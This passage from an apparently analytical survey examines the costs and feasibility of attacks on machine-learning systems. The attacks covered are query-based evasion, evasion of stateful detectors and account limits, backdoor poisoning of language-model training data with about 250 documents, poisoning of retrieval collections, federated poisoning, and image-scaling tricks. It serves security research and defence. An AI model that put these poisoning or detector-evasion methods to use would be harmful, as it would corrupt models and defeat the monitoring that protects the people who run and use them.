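The last column adds up to (0.16, 0.08). Dividing by 2nσ, which is 0.4, gives the true gradient, (0.4, 0.2). With only the pair in the top row, the estimate would be (0.6, 0.6). Its proportions are wrong, but the attack uses only the sign of each number, so the attacker would still make both pixels brighter.

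Ilyas and colleagues spent 50 queries, or 25 pairs, on each estimate, so an attack that takes 200 steps uses 10,000 queries. Testing 25 directions is enough, even in a space with 268,203 dimensions, because the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is reliably positive, whereas a random guess's is negative half the time. The estimate's cosine is typically only about 0.01, compared with a magnitude of about 0.002 for a random guess. If the gradient stayed the same for all 200 steps, the errors would partly cancel and the combined cosine would reach about 0.14. By the first-order estimate used for surrogates, the attacker would then need a change about seven times as large as someone who knew the parameters would need.

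The attacker could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, so this limit was evidently loose enough for the attack to work.

An attacker with partial information sees scores only for the top classes. To get a picture of skiers labeled as a dog, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues therefore starts with a picture of a dog and gradually turns it into the picture of the skiers, keeping "dog" among the visible classes throughout. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, this worked for 93.6% of images and took a median of 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also used it to make Google's Cloud Vision label the skiers as a dog.

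### What labels alone reveal

If the attacker sees only a label, the two queries in each pair usually return the same answer because the change to the image is small, and the estimated gradient is then zero. But the attacker can still estimate how far an image is from a change of label. Ilyas and colleagues send 50 copies of the image with slight random noise and count how many get the label they want. If 30 noisy copies of one image are labeled "dog" and 38 copies of another are, the second image is probably further from the point where the label would change. The attacker can use this count in place of the score and estimate the gradient as before.

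Without the top score, the attack needs far more queries than it does with partial information. Each substitute score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate needs 50 scores, for a total of 2,500 queries per step. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is 54 times the median with partial information, close to the 50-fold increase expected from using 50 queries per score. At ClarifAI's price, hiding the top score would have raised the cost of a typical attack from about $120 to about $6,500.

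Other label-only attacks measure the distance from the original image to the point where the label changes. The attacker picks a direction in which the label eventually changes and finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. The attacker then varies the direction and keeps the variations that bring the point closer to the original image. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), label-only attacks remain difficult because the label usually changes only near the boundary between labels, so the whole search has to take place in a narrow region.

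The first attack of this type needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

### Newer query counts

Hiding the scores still helped considerably in 2023. Suya and colleagues reported that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that use scores, likewise reports that attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with only labels.

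Some of the apparent progress since 2018 comes from an easier goal. Many recent figures count the queries needed to cause any error, which takes far fewer than causing a specific one. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), an attack that used scores caused errors in two image classifiers 99.2% and 100% of the time, with medians of 66 and 79 queries. We can't conclude that causing a specific error, such as getting an image labeled as a dog, now takes 70 queries instead of thousands.

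Surrogate models can also replace many of the queries. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four surrogates. The attacker first tried images that fooled the surrogates, then used a query-based attack only on those that didn't fool the target. This cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and the attack succeeded on every image with or without the surrogates. Secrecy and query limits are therefore not independent protections, because an attacker who can find good surrogates needs fewer queries.

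The average number of queries an attack needs can be a poor guide to setting a limit. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) started a label-only attack from an image pattern computed on CLIP, a public image model. This cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, but half of the images needed no more than 12. A limit of 100 queries, though far below the average, would therefore still let at least half of the attacks succeed. An attacker who can choose among several images could use one that needs few queries.

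The query budget can also change which attack looks best. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes comparing attacks on language models at the same number of calls to the target.

### The 2021 phishing contest

The number of queries is a good measure of an attack's cost if queries are the main expense. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a contest in which people's time probably cost more than queries. Machine learning security practitioners ran the contest from 6 August to 17 September 2021. They gave contestants the code of ten phishing pages and asked them to change it so that the pages looked the same to a visitor but evaded seven detectors.

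Contestants couldn't inspect the detectors, but could submit any page and see the phishing probability that each detector gave it. A page evaded a detector if the probability was below 0.1, and the highest possible score was 70. Queries were unlimited, but the ranking also depended on how many each team used. A public leaderboard showed everyone's score and query count.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

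| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two scientists from Kaspersky |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Size not reported |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Size not reported |

Even a team that got everything right at the first attempt would have needed 70 queries, one for each combination of page and detector. The winning attack used 320 queries, and the fourth-place attack used 9,982, about 31 times as many. At ClarifAI's 2018 price, the winner's queries would cost less than a dollar and the fourth-place team's would cost $24, a difference that would not have paid for an hour of an expert's time.

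The winners relied on sophisticated changes to the pages' code that required detailed knowledge of HTML. The fourth team probably automated its attack, with little human effort. The person in third place had a perfect score by day 12, a month before the winners.

Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners put in eight times as much effort as third place. Their own figures give a factor of seven, because two people for 42 days is 84 person-days and one person for 12 days is 12. That assumes both winners worked from the first day, but they made their first submission on day 31. The organisers logged submissions but not individual queries, so nobody outside the team knows what the winners did before then. If they started on day 31, they spent at most 24 person-days, twice as many as third place. None of these figures measures hours worked.

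The leaderboard also affected the results. From day 12, every team knew it needed fewer than 608 queries to win. The winners later said they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the score with 343 queries appeared on day 41, and seven hours later the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector. But Apruzzese and colleagues agree that the competition pushed the top two teams to save queries. A phisher with no such reason to save them might well have preferred the fourth team's method.

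A query count also leaves out delay. Suppose a system returns each verdict a day after the query. An attack that sends 10,000 queries in 200 rounds of 50 then takes 200 days, because the attacker needs the results of each round to plan the next, while an attack that sends all 10,000 at once takes one day. A phisher who has to wait for a blocklist to update faces the same kind of delay, so the number of rounds may matter more than the number of phishing pages they test.

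Suya and colleagues found that the success rates of query-based attacks can look different when researchers compare them by running time. They recommend reporting running time alongside the number of queries.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Because a flagged query may lead to a ban, Debenedetti and colleagues count flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, c₀ is the base cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged query.

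Researchers ran several label-only attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as raising an alarm if the classifier gave it the picture's original class. The median number of queries ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack, and between 50% and 84% of queries raised an alarm. Much of this is because the attacks use binary search to find the decision boundary, and each query in that search is about equally likely to fall on either side.

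An attacker can also start from an input that the system accepts and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, stopping at the first alarm. This takes many queries, but only one of them is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until the first alarm, go back one step, and continue with small ones. The table compares the methods for a boundary that is equally likely to lie at any of 10,000 positions. It sets c₀ to 1 and gives approximate averages.

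| Search method | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c_flagged is 10 | Cost if it is 1,000 | Cost if it is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the interval | 14 | 7 | 84 | 7,014 | 70,014 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 100 | 2 | 120 | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Small steps only | 5,000 | 1 | 5,010 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Each method does best at one of the three weights given to a flagged query, so an attack that uses few queries in total may be the worst choice against a system that penalizes flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and X that a flagged query should count 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

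Debenedetti and colleagues then tested an attack on a commercial detector of pornographic images. The original version needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 25 accounts with the original version and 12 with the new one. These account numbers are calculated, because the detector had no penalties. The changes to the images were noticeable. For attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each colour value, avoiding flags took 350 to 1,420 times as many queries, which the researchers consider likely to be impractical.

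Limits on unflagged queries can also hold an attacker back. *Rewriting the Budget* considers an attack on X that makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. But X also limits posts per day, and an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 more accounts for the unflagged queries. An attacker could use fewer accounts by taking longer. The paper's method balances the burden of flagged and unflagged queries, which lowers the total burden by up to 40% in some settings.

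Penalties for flagged queries also reduce the advantage of seeing scores. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden input itself, so the system flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. An attack that needs 66 queries might therefore produce about 65 flags. Attacks computed entirely on a surrogate produce none before the final attempt. But an attacker who trains the surrogate on the target's own verdicts must submit forbidden inputs to the target, and the system will flag those too.

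### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Counting alarms misses an attacker whose queries mostly look harmless. A system can instead look for runs of similar queries, like the detector Eykholt and colleagues tested. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector measures the average distance between each new query and the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and bans the account if that distance is too small.

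*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this detector for catching only a small share of the queries in an attack, which lets a persistent attacker continue with other accounts. Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects any query that closely matches an earlier one. No attack succeeded against it in its developers' tests. They assumed that the store would have to be emptied about once a day, and calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

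This result did not hold against attacks designed for such detectors. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six existing attacks and tried them on Blacklight and three other detectors. Success rates rose from almost 0% against the best detector to almost 100% on several datasets. The attacker didn't need to know which detector the system used, or whether it had one. The attacker can infer from a rejection that the query was too similar to an earlier one, and then keep later queries far enough apart. Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the detectors, but the attacks remained highly successful.

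A stricter detector would catch more of these attacks but would also flag more ordinary customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose successive pictures are almost the same. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) similarly objects to any method that compares queries one pair at a time, since harmless queries may be unexpectedly alike.

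Monitoring queries also does little against an attacker whose first guesses are good. In a 2020 malware contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, the winning defence included a layer meant to counter attackers who query the detector repeatedly. The defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. Yet the winning attackers used a simple, known technique to get all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector.

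### Spreading queries over many accounts

A company may limit each customer's queries or examine them separately from other customers' queries for signs of an attack. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, argue that both defences fail to stop model extraction by an organised attacker, who can divide the queries among many identities.

The PRADA defence measures how far each customer's queries lie from one another and raises an alarm if the distances have an unusual distribution. It needs about 100 queries from a customer before it can run this test. If an extraction attack takes 2,500 queries, an attacker who spreads them evenly over 26 accounts sends at most 97 from each, so the test never runs. Schwarzer and colleagues report that spreading queries across accounts in this way reduced PRADA's detection performance to zero.

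The company could pool all queries and look for an attack in the combined traffic. Schwarzer and colleagues argue that the attacker can then hide the extraction among enough ordinary queries to make the combined traffic look normal. A stricter test will block legitimate customers. One configuration in their paper has 400 accounts, 2,500 extraction queries and 99% ordinary traffic.

Such mixing has a cost that they overlook when they conclude it can make global monitoring useless in practice. If only 1% of the attacker's queries contribute to the extraction, 2,500 useful queries require 250,000 in total. At $2.40 per thousand, the bill rises from $6 to $600. Global monitoring can therefore make an attack more expensive even if it never detects one, although $600 would hardly deter a state or a rival company.

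A query limit per account adds the price of an account to each batch of queries, but it doesn't cap the total number an attacker can send. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one defence against extraction can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model.

How much a per-account query limit holds an attacker back depends on the price of an account and the number of queries the attack needs. Suppose an account costs $1 and allows 99 queries. The limit then adds $26 to the cost of the extraction attack, which uses 2,500 queries, and about $27,000 to the cost of the 2018 label-only attack, which uses 2.7 million. If identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $20, the added costs are $520 and about $545,000. An attack that succeeds within 12 queries needs only one account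 at either price.

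## What an attacker can do with access to one part of the pipeline

An attacker who sends queries has access only to the pipeline's input and output. Other attackers never query the system but can alter data it takes in, such as the web pages it is trained on. Apruzzese and colleagues noticed a growing number of papers about attackers who target components other than the model. How much harm such an attacker can do depends on which component they reach.

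### Buying a place in a public image dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the domain names on these lists had expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed.

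This attacker needs to know only the published list, and can't add addresses to it or change its captions. To test whether controlling the images alone was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They picked images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

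The publisher of a list can prevent this by adding a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Downloaders then discard any image that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites also resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so discarding every mismatch would have removed 62% of them.

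### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

Experiments on language models used to give the poisoner a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

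The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if success required poisoning 0.1% of the text. The last row is hypothetical because the experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens.

| Size of the training set | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
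|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

Training on more text protects developers if an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, because the attacker's work then grows with the dataset, by 1,250-fold from the top row to the bottom one. More text doesn't help if the attack needs a fixed number of documents, and collecting more of the web also gives the attacker more places to plant them.

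Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must train on poisoned text for a certain number of steps before it learns the trigger. In a smaller experiment, the model needed more poisoned documents in total when each step contained more of them. Clean text probably does little to reverse this learning because it rarely contains the trigger phrase.

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the earlier stage, survives realistic fine-tuning. More training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching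 from English to German, and more complicated ones may take more poisoned documents.

### Getting 250 documents into the training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it would be for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites to poison training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of pages, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data.

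Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, so the number would be higher if moderators delete spam. The comments also averaged 38 words, so 250 of them would contain under 10,000 words. That is a small fraction of the text that Souly and colleagues planted, and it might not be enough.

Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which biased the models towards that company. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of the bias. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models may therefore be harder to influence in this way, even if they are no harder to backdoor.

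For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the share still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Suppose a is 1.5. The share that 420,000 tokens make up is about 22 times smaller in a set of 260 billion tokens than in one of 12 billion. If C stayed the same, the damage would be about 100 times smaller.

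Many AI systems search a collection of documents before they answer a question, so an attacker may be able to manipulate the answers by adding documents to that collection, without touching the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that planted five documents for each targeted question and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs write access to the collection, which is much easier to get for a public wiki than for a company's internal files.

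### Poisoning through other people's phones

Federated learning gives outsiders a different way to influence training. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn from what people type without sending the text to the company. Each phone trains the model a little on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a server, which averages it with updates from other phones. An attacker who controls a phone can choose the update it sends.

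Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that earlier papers let the attacker control far too many participants, often a fifth or more. In a service with ten million phones, a fifth would be two million. They considered at most 0.1% to be realistic. With so few phones, attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy had little effect, even against simple defences.

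One such defence is to shorten any update that is longer than some limit B. Suppose the server averages 1,000 updates and one comes from an attacker. Without the limit, the attacker can multiply that update by 1,000 to cancel out the averaging. With the limit, they can move the average by at most B/1,000. An attacker who controlled 200 of the 1,000 phones could move it by up to B/5, so the strength of the attack depends heavily on how many phones the attacker is assumed to control.

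This result is compatible with the one on 250 documents because the attackers have different goals. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attackers who try to make the model worse for everyone, and updates from every uncompromised phone counteract that. Few of those phones would counteract a backdoor whose trigger their owners never type, so the study shouldn't reassure a company worried about backdoors.

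### Hiding one image inside another

Most image classifiers accept only one size of image, so the system first shrinks whatever it receives. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can exploit this step to give the model a different picture from the one a person sees. Suppose the system shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from every four-by-four block, which discards about 94% of the pixels. An attacker can take a picture of sheep and replace only the pixels that the system keeps with a picture of a wolf. The model then receives the wolf, while a person looking at the full-size image still sees sheep, perhaps with some faint specks.

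The model then outputs "wolf", which is correct for the shrunken image it received, so training it to resist altered images would not help. The attacker needs to know only the image size the model accepts and the method used to shrink images to that size. Xiao and colleagues fooled commercial services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent this way.

The remedy is to average all 16 pixels in each block during preprocessing. An attacker who wants to darken one pixel of the small image by 100 levels then has to darken the block by an average of 100 levels, which a person would notice. The phishing detector already has some protection, because the company's own browser draws the page and the phisher doesn't choose the window size.

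Preprocessing can also hinder an attacker. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found in *Preprocessors Matter!* that a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier made label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. If the system crops away the outer 40% of the pixels, for example, changes there can't affect the label, but an attacker who doesn't know about the crop wastes queries on them. When the attacker first worked out the preprocessing, which took a few hundred queries, the attacks became as effective as they were against the classifier alone. A secret preprocessing step may therefore stop an attacker who has 50 queries, but it only slightly delays one who has 10,000.

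### Changing a real program

In experiments on malware and network traffic, researchers can edit a detector's input features directly, but a real malware attacker has to edit the program.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sets out four conditions that a change to a real object must meet. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function and look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the change must survive preprocessing. Attackers also usually can't change one feature without changing others.

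Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.5, and a feature common in harmless apps has a weight of −2. If an attacker can edit the features directly, adding that feature lowers the score to −0.5 and the app passes. An attacker who edits the app itself must add working code to produce the feature, and that code also adds two others with weights of 0.4 and 0.5. The score is then 0.4, so the detector still flags the app.

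These constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless apps to malicious ones and got them past both the Android malware detector Drebin and a hardened version of it. Their attacker had complete knowledge of both detectors, so an outsider with the same control over the app might do much worse.

### Changing traffic before it exists

In *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2021) call their attacker on live network traffic "blind" because the attacker has to act before the later packets exist. The attacker can delay packets or add dummy ones, but can't make a packet arrive before it is sent. The targets included systems that infer which website someone is visiting from the timing and size of encrypted packets, so the "attacker" may be someone who wants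 to browse in private.

An attacker who sees a whole connection x can choose the best change δ for it and achieves an average loss of

E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ].

A blind attacker prepares one change in advance for all connections and achieves

max E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ],

which can't be higher. Both maxima are over the changes δ that the network allows. Suppose half of all connections are fooled only by a delay at the start and the other half only by a delay at the end, and the attacker can afford just one delay. Someone who sees the whole connection always succeeds, and a blind attacker succeeds half the time.

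Nasr and colleagues nevertheless found blind changes that were highly effective. The traffic analysis systems evidently had weaknesses that applied across many connections, so the attacker lost little by not seeing the upcoming traffic.

### Attackers who share what they learn

Attackers with access to different parts of a pipeline can also help one another. *SoK*, the June 2026 survey of colluding attackers, covers 40 papers on this. In 28 of them, an attacker poisons the training data to make a later attack easier, for example by making the model memorise particular records. In the other 12, the attackers all act after training and pass on what they find. An attacker searching for an input that evades a model usually throws away the failed queries, but another attacker could use those queries and the model's answers to train a surrogate, and the two could share the cost of the queries.

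Duddu and colleagues also tested five combinations of attacks that they had not found in earlier work. In one, an attacker copied a face classifier by querying it and gave the copies to a second attacker, who wanted to know whether 45% or 55% of the faces in the training data were men's. The second attacker guessed correctly 70% of the time with independently trained models and 98% or 99% of the time with the copies. Part of this gain came from a larger query budget, because the independent models had required no queries. One person with that budget could have carried out both attacks.

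In three of the other combinations, one attacker reconstructed training records and passed them to a second, who was attacking the privacy of the data. This helped in all three, but the gains in membership inference were small. At a 1% false-positive rate, the second attacker identified 1.5% of the training images without help and 3.5% when reconstructions made up half of their own data. When reconstructions made up three-quarters, they identified only 2.1%, perhaps because the errors in the reconstructions added up. The first attacker had full access to the model, so the pair was not very constrained.

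Poisoning did not help with model extraction. On one image dataset, the attacker's copy agreed with the target on 67% of test images when the target was unpoisoned, and on only about 40% when it was poisoned. The poison also cut the target's accuracy from 62% to 34%. A company that compares each new model with the old one before using it, as Bitton and colleagues say production systems do, would have noticed the drop.

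### Overloading a chain of models

An attacker who controls only the input can still do harm at later points in the pipeline. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, attacked systems in which one model's output decides how much work the next models have to do. In their traffic-monitoring system, a detector finds people and cars in an image. It sends each person to a face recogniser and each car to a licence-plate reader. The cost of an image x is

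cost(x) = Σ nᵥ(x) cᵥ(x),

where nᵥ is the number of items that reach component v and cᵥ is the cost of processing one of them.

In a version built from fully trained models, processing a face takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations and processing a licence plate takes about 332 billion. Making the detector report 50 nonexistent people adds about 520 billion operations, while 50 nonexistent cars add 16,600 billion. The attack therefore starts by finding the route through the pipeline that requires the most computation, then alters the image to send as many false detections as possible down it.

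With perfect knowledge of the models, Li and colleagues increased the computation 329-fold to 2,408-fold across five pipelines. Earlier attacks, designed to overload the detector without considering where its output goes, increased it at most 117-fold. An attacker who knew how the components were connected but had to use a surrogate for the detector increased it 3.6-fold to 58-fold. This attacker could use the models' published specifications to estimate how much computation each route required.

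Li and colleagues then tested the traffic system under conditions closer to real use. When every image was an attack, the system slowed from 0.58 images a second to 0.006. Limiting the queue between the models raised the speed to between 0.29 and 0.40, but the system then dropped at least 96% of the requests to read a plate. Li and colleagues conclude that the system would miss 96% of passing vehicles, but this is a guess because they didn't count how many of the dropped requests concerned real cars.

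The attack did less damage when it altered only one image in 100, cutting the speed from 0.66 images a second to 0.32. Processing images in batches and ignoring less certain detections raised the speed to 0.69, although the plate reader still handled about 13 times as many requests as it did without an attack.

The attack changes the brightness of individual pixels by up to 4%. Any user of a website that accepts uploads can make this change before uploading an image. With a roadside camera, the attacker would have to alter the digital video on its way to the detector, and someone with that access could cut the feed instead.

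### What each kind of access costs

Attackers can most easily access things they already control, such as an app they wrote, a phone they own or an image they upload. They can also reach public training data by buying expired domains for $60 a year. An attacker who relies on comments instead needs a great many attempts.

Later stages of training are much harder to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on fine-tuning assume access that ordinary web users don't have. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that few researchers have studied whether this would work in practice.

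Bitton and colleagues describe attacks that assume even more. These attacks poison the step where a system selects its features, so that it picks the ones the attacker wants. The gradient-based version has the same requirements as other gradient-based poisoning, and an intruder who met them could probably steal the model or the data directly.

An attacker may also have easy access to only part of a component. A phisher can get images into a phishing detector's training data by publishing pages ambiguous enough to be sent to an analyst, but the analyst chooses the labels. The phisher could try an attack that changes only images, like the one on LAION-400M. An attack that needs wrong labels would also require fooling or bribing the analyst.

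## What deployed systems expose and how they are attacked

An attack that needs 500 queries, or control of a tenth of the training data, threatens only systems that give an outsider that much access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry to find out how many systems allow such access.

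They recruited unpaid participants from April to July 2023 through social media, online communities and direct messages. Nearly half of the participants lived in Northern or Southern Europe and about a fifth in North America. Just over half had models in production. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Each participant picked one project and reported, among other things, whether outsiders could see its training data and parameters, and how many queries outsiders could send.

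### What outsiders can reach

| What outsiders could reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries or outputs, but not both | 7.4% |
| Queries, outputs and training data | 2.6% |
| Queries, outputs and parameters | 1.8% |
| Queries, outputs, training data and parameters | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| At least one answer missing | 25.1% |

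Of the 203 participants who answered all the questions behind this table, about 52% let outsiders both query the model and see its outputs, with or without further access, and 34% gave them no access. Grosse and colleagues list the 7.4% as systems that accept queries without returning outputs. Their other figures suggest that these systems instead show outputs without accepting queries, because 49.1% of participants said outsiders could see outputs and only 39.5% said outsiders could send queries. This can happen if, for instance, a website publishes a model's forecasts.

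By this account, outsiders seldom have perfect knowledge of a model. Only 4.1% of participants said outsiders could both query the model and see its parameters, while 34.6% said outsiders could query it but not see its parameters.

The true exposure may be greater, since participants could report only the access they knew about. A 2021 study of mobile apps by Sun and colleagues, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of the apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs such an app has a copy of the parameters, even if the developer considers them private. Grosse and colleagues also counted a company's clients as insiders, so a system may appear in the survey as closed even though every paying customer can query it, and an attacker can often become a customer.

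Participants who knew more about security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the application. A company that sells predictions has to answer queries even if its engineers understand the risk.

### Query budgets in papers and in practice

Grosse and colleagues compared participants' answers with the number of queries that published attacks need. They took the query counts from two earlier surveys, one of 11 papers on evasion and the other of 40 papers on model extraction.

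| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

In the original table, the row for unlimited queries also contains the numbers 11 and 40, which appear to be column totals rather than counts of papers that assumed unlimited queries.

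Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers focus on the wrong query budgets. Most of the attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of participants set a limit in that range. Most of the others allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

This comparison makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. A better measure of an attack's reach is the share of participants who allow at least as many queries as it needs. That share is 16.7% for an attack with 100,000 queries, 24.1% for one with 1,000 and 28.9% for one with 100. An attack that needs far fewer than 100 might reach up to 44.4%. Cutting an attack from 100,000 queries to 1,000 therefore adds 7.4 percentage points to its reach, while cutting it from 100 to far fewer might add up to 15.5.

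The 36.5% reported for "none" probably includes systems that allow a few queries. The lowest option on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10" over the whole time the model is available. Grosse and colleagues also mention three groups of participants who allowed fewer than 10 queries. Together they make up 26.3% of the sample, which is more than the entire row for fewer than 100. The difference between zero and nine queries matters because an attacker with a good surrogate may need only one.

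The limits also apply to a single outsider, and an attacker with many accounts can exceed them. Participants were free to guess, and the sampling error is about six percentage points, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The survey is also a poor guide to products built on language models. It took place in 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. More than half of the participants described models that take between 10 and 1,000 numbers as input, which is typical of systems that score loans or detect faults in machines.

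### Access to training data

Outsiders had direct access to the training data in only 6.6% of cases. But an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it, so Grosse and colleagues asked how much of the data came from public sources and compared the answers with the share of training data that published attacks alter.

Of 16 papers on poisoning that Cinà and colleagues surveyed, 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30% and 12 assumed less. In practice, 30.3% of questionnaire participants used no public data, and 20.4% got less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% were in the 10% to 30% range that researchers study most. This figure is an estimate because the questionnaire's options jumped from "10% to 15%" to "25% to 50%".

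The public share of the training data is only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter. If a company takes 40% of its images from the web, an attacker would have to control every source website to alter all of them. In the 2023 study of expired domains, an attacker could control about 0.01% of a dataset for $60 a year. A paper whose attacker alters 10% of the data assumes control of a thousand times that share, even if the victim trains entirely on public data.

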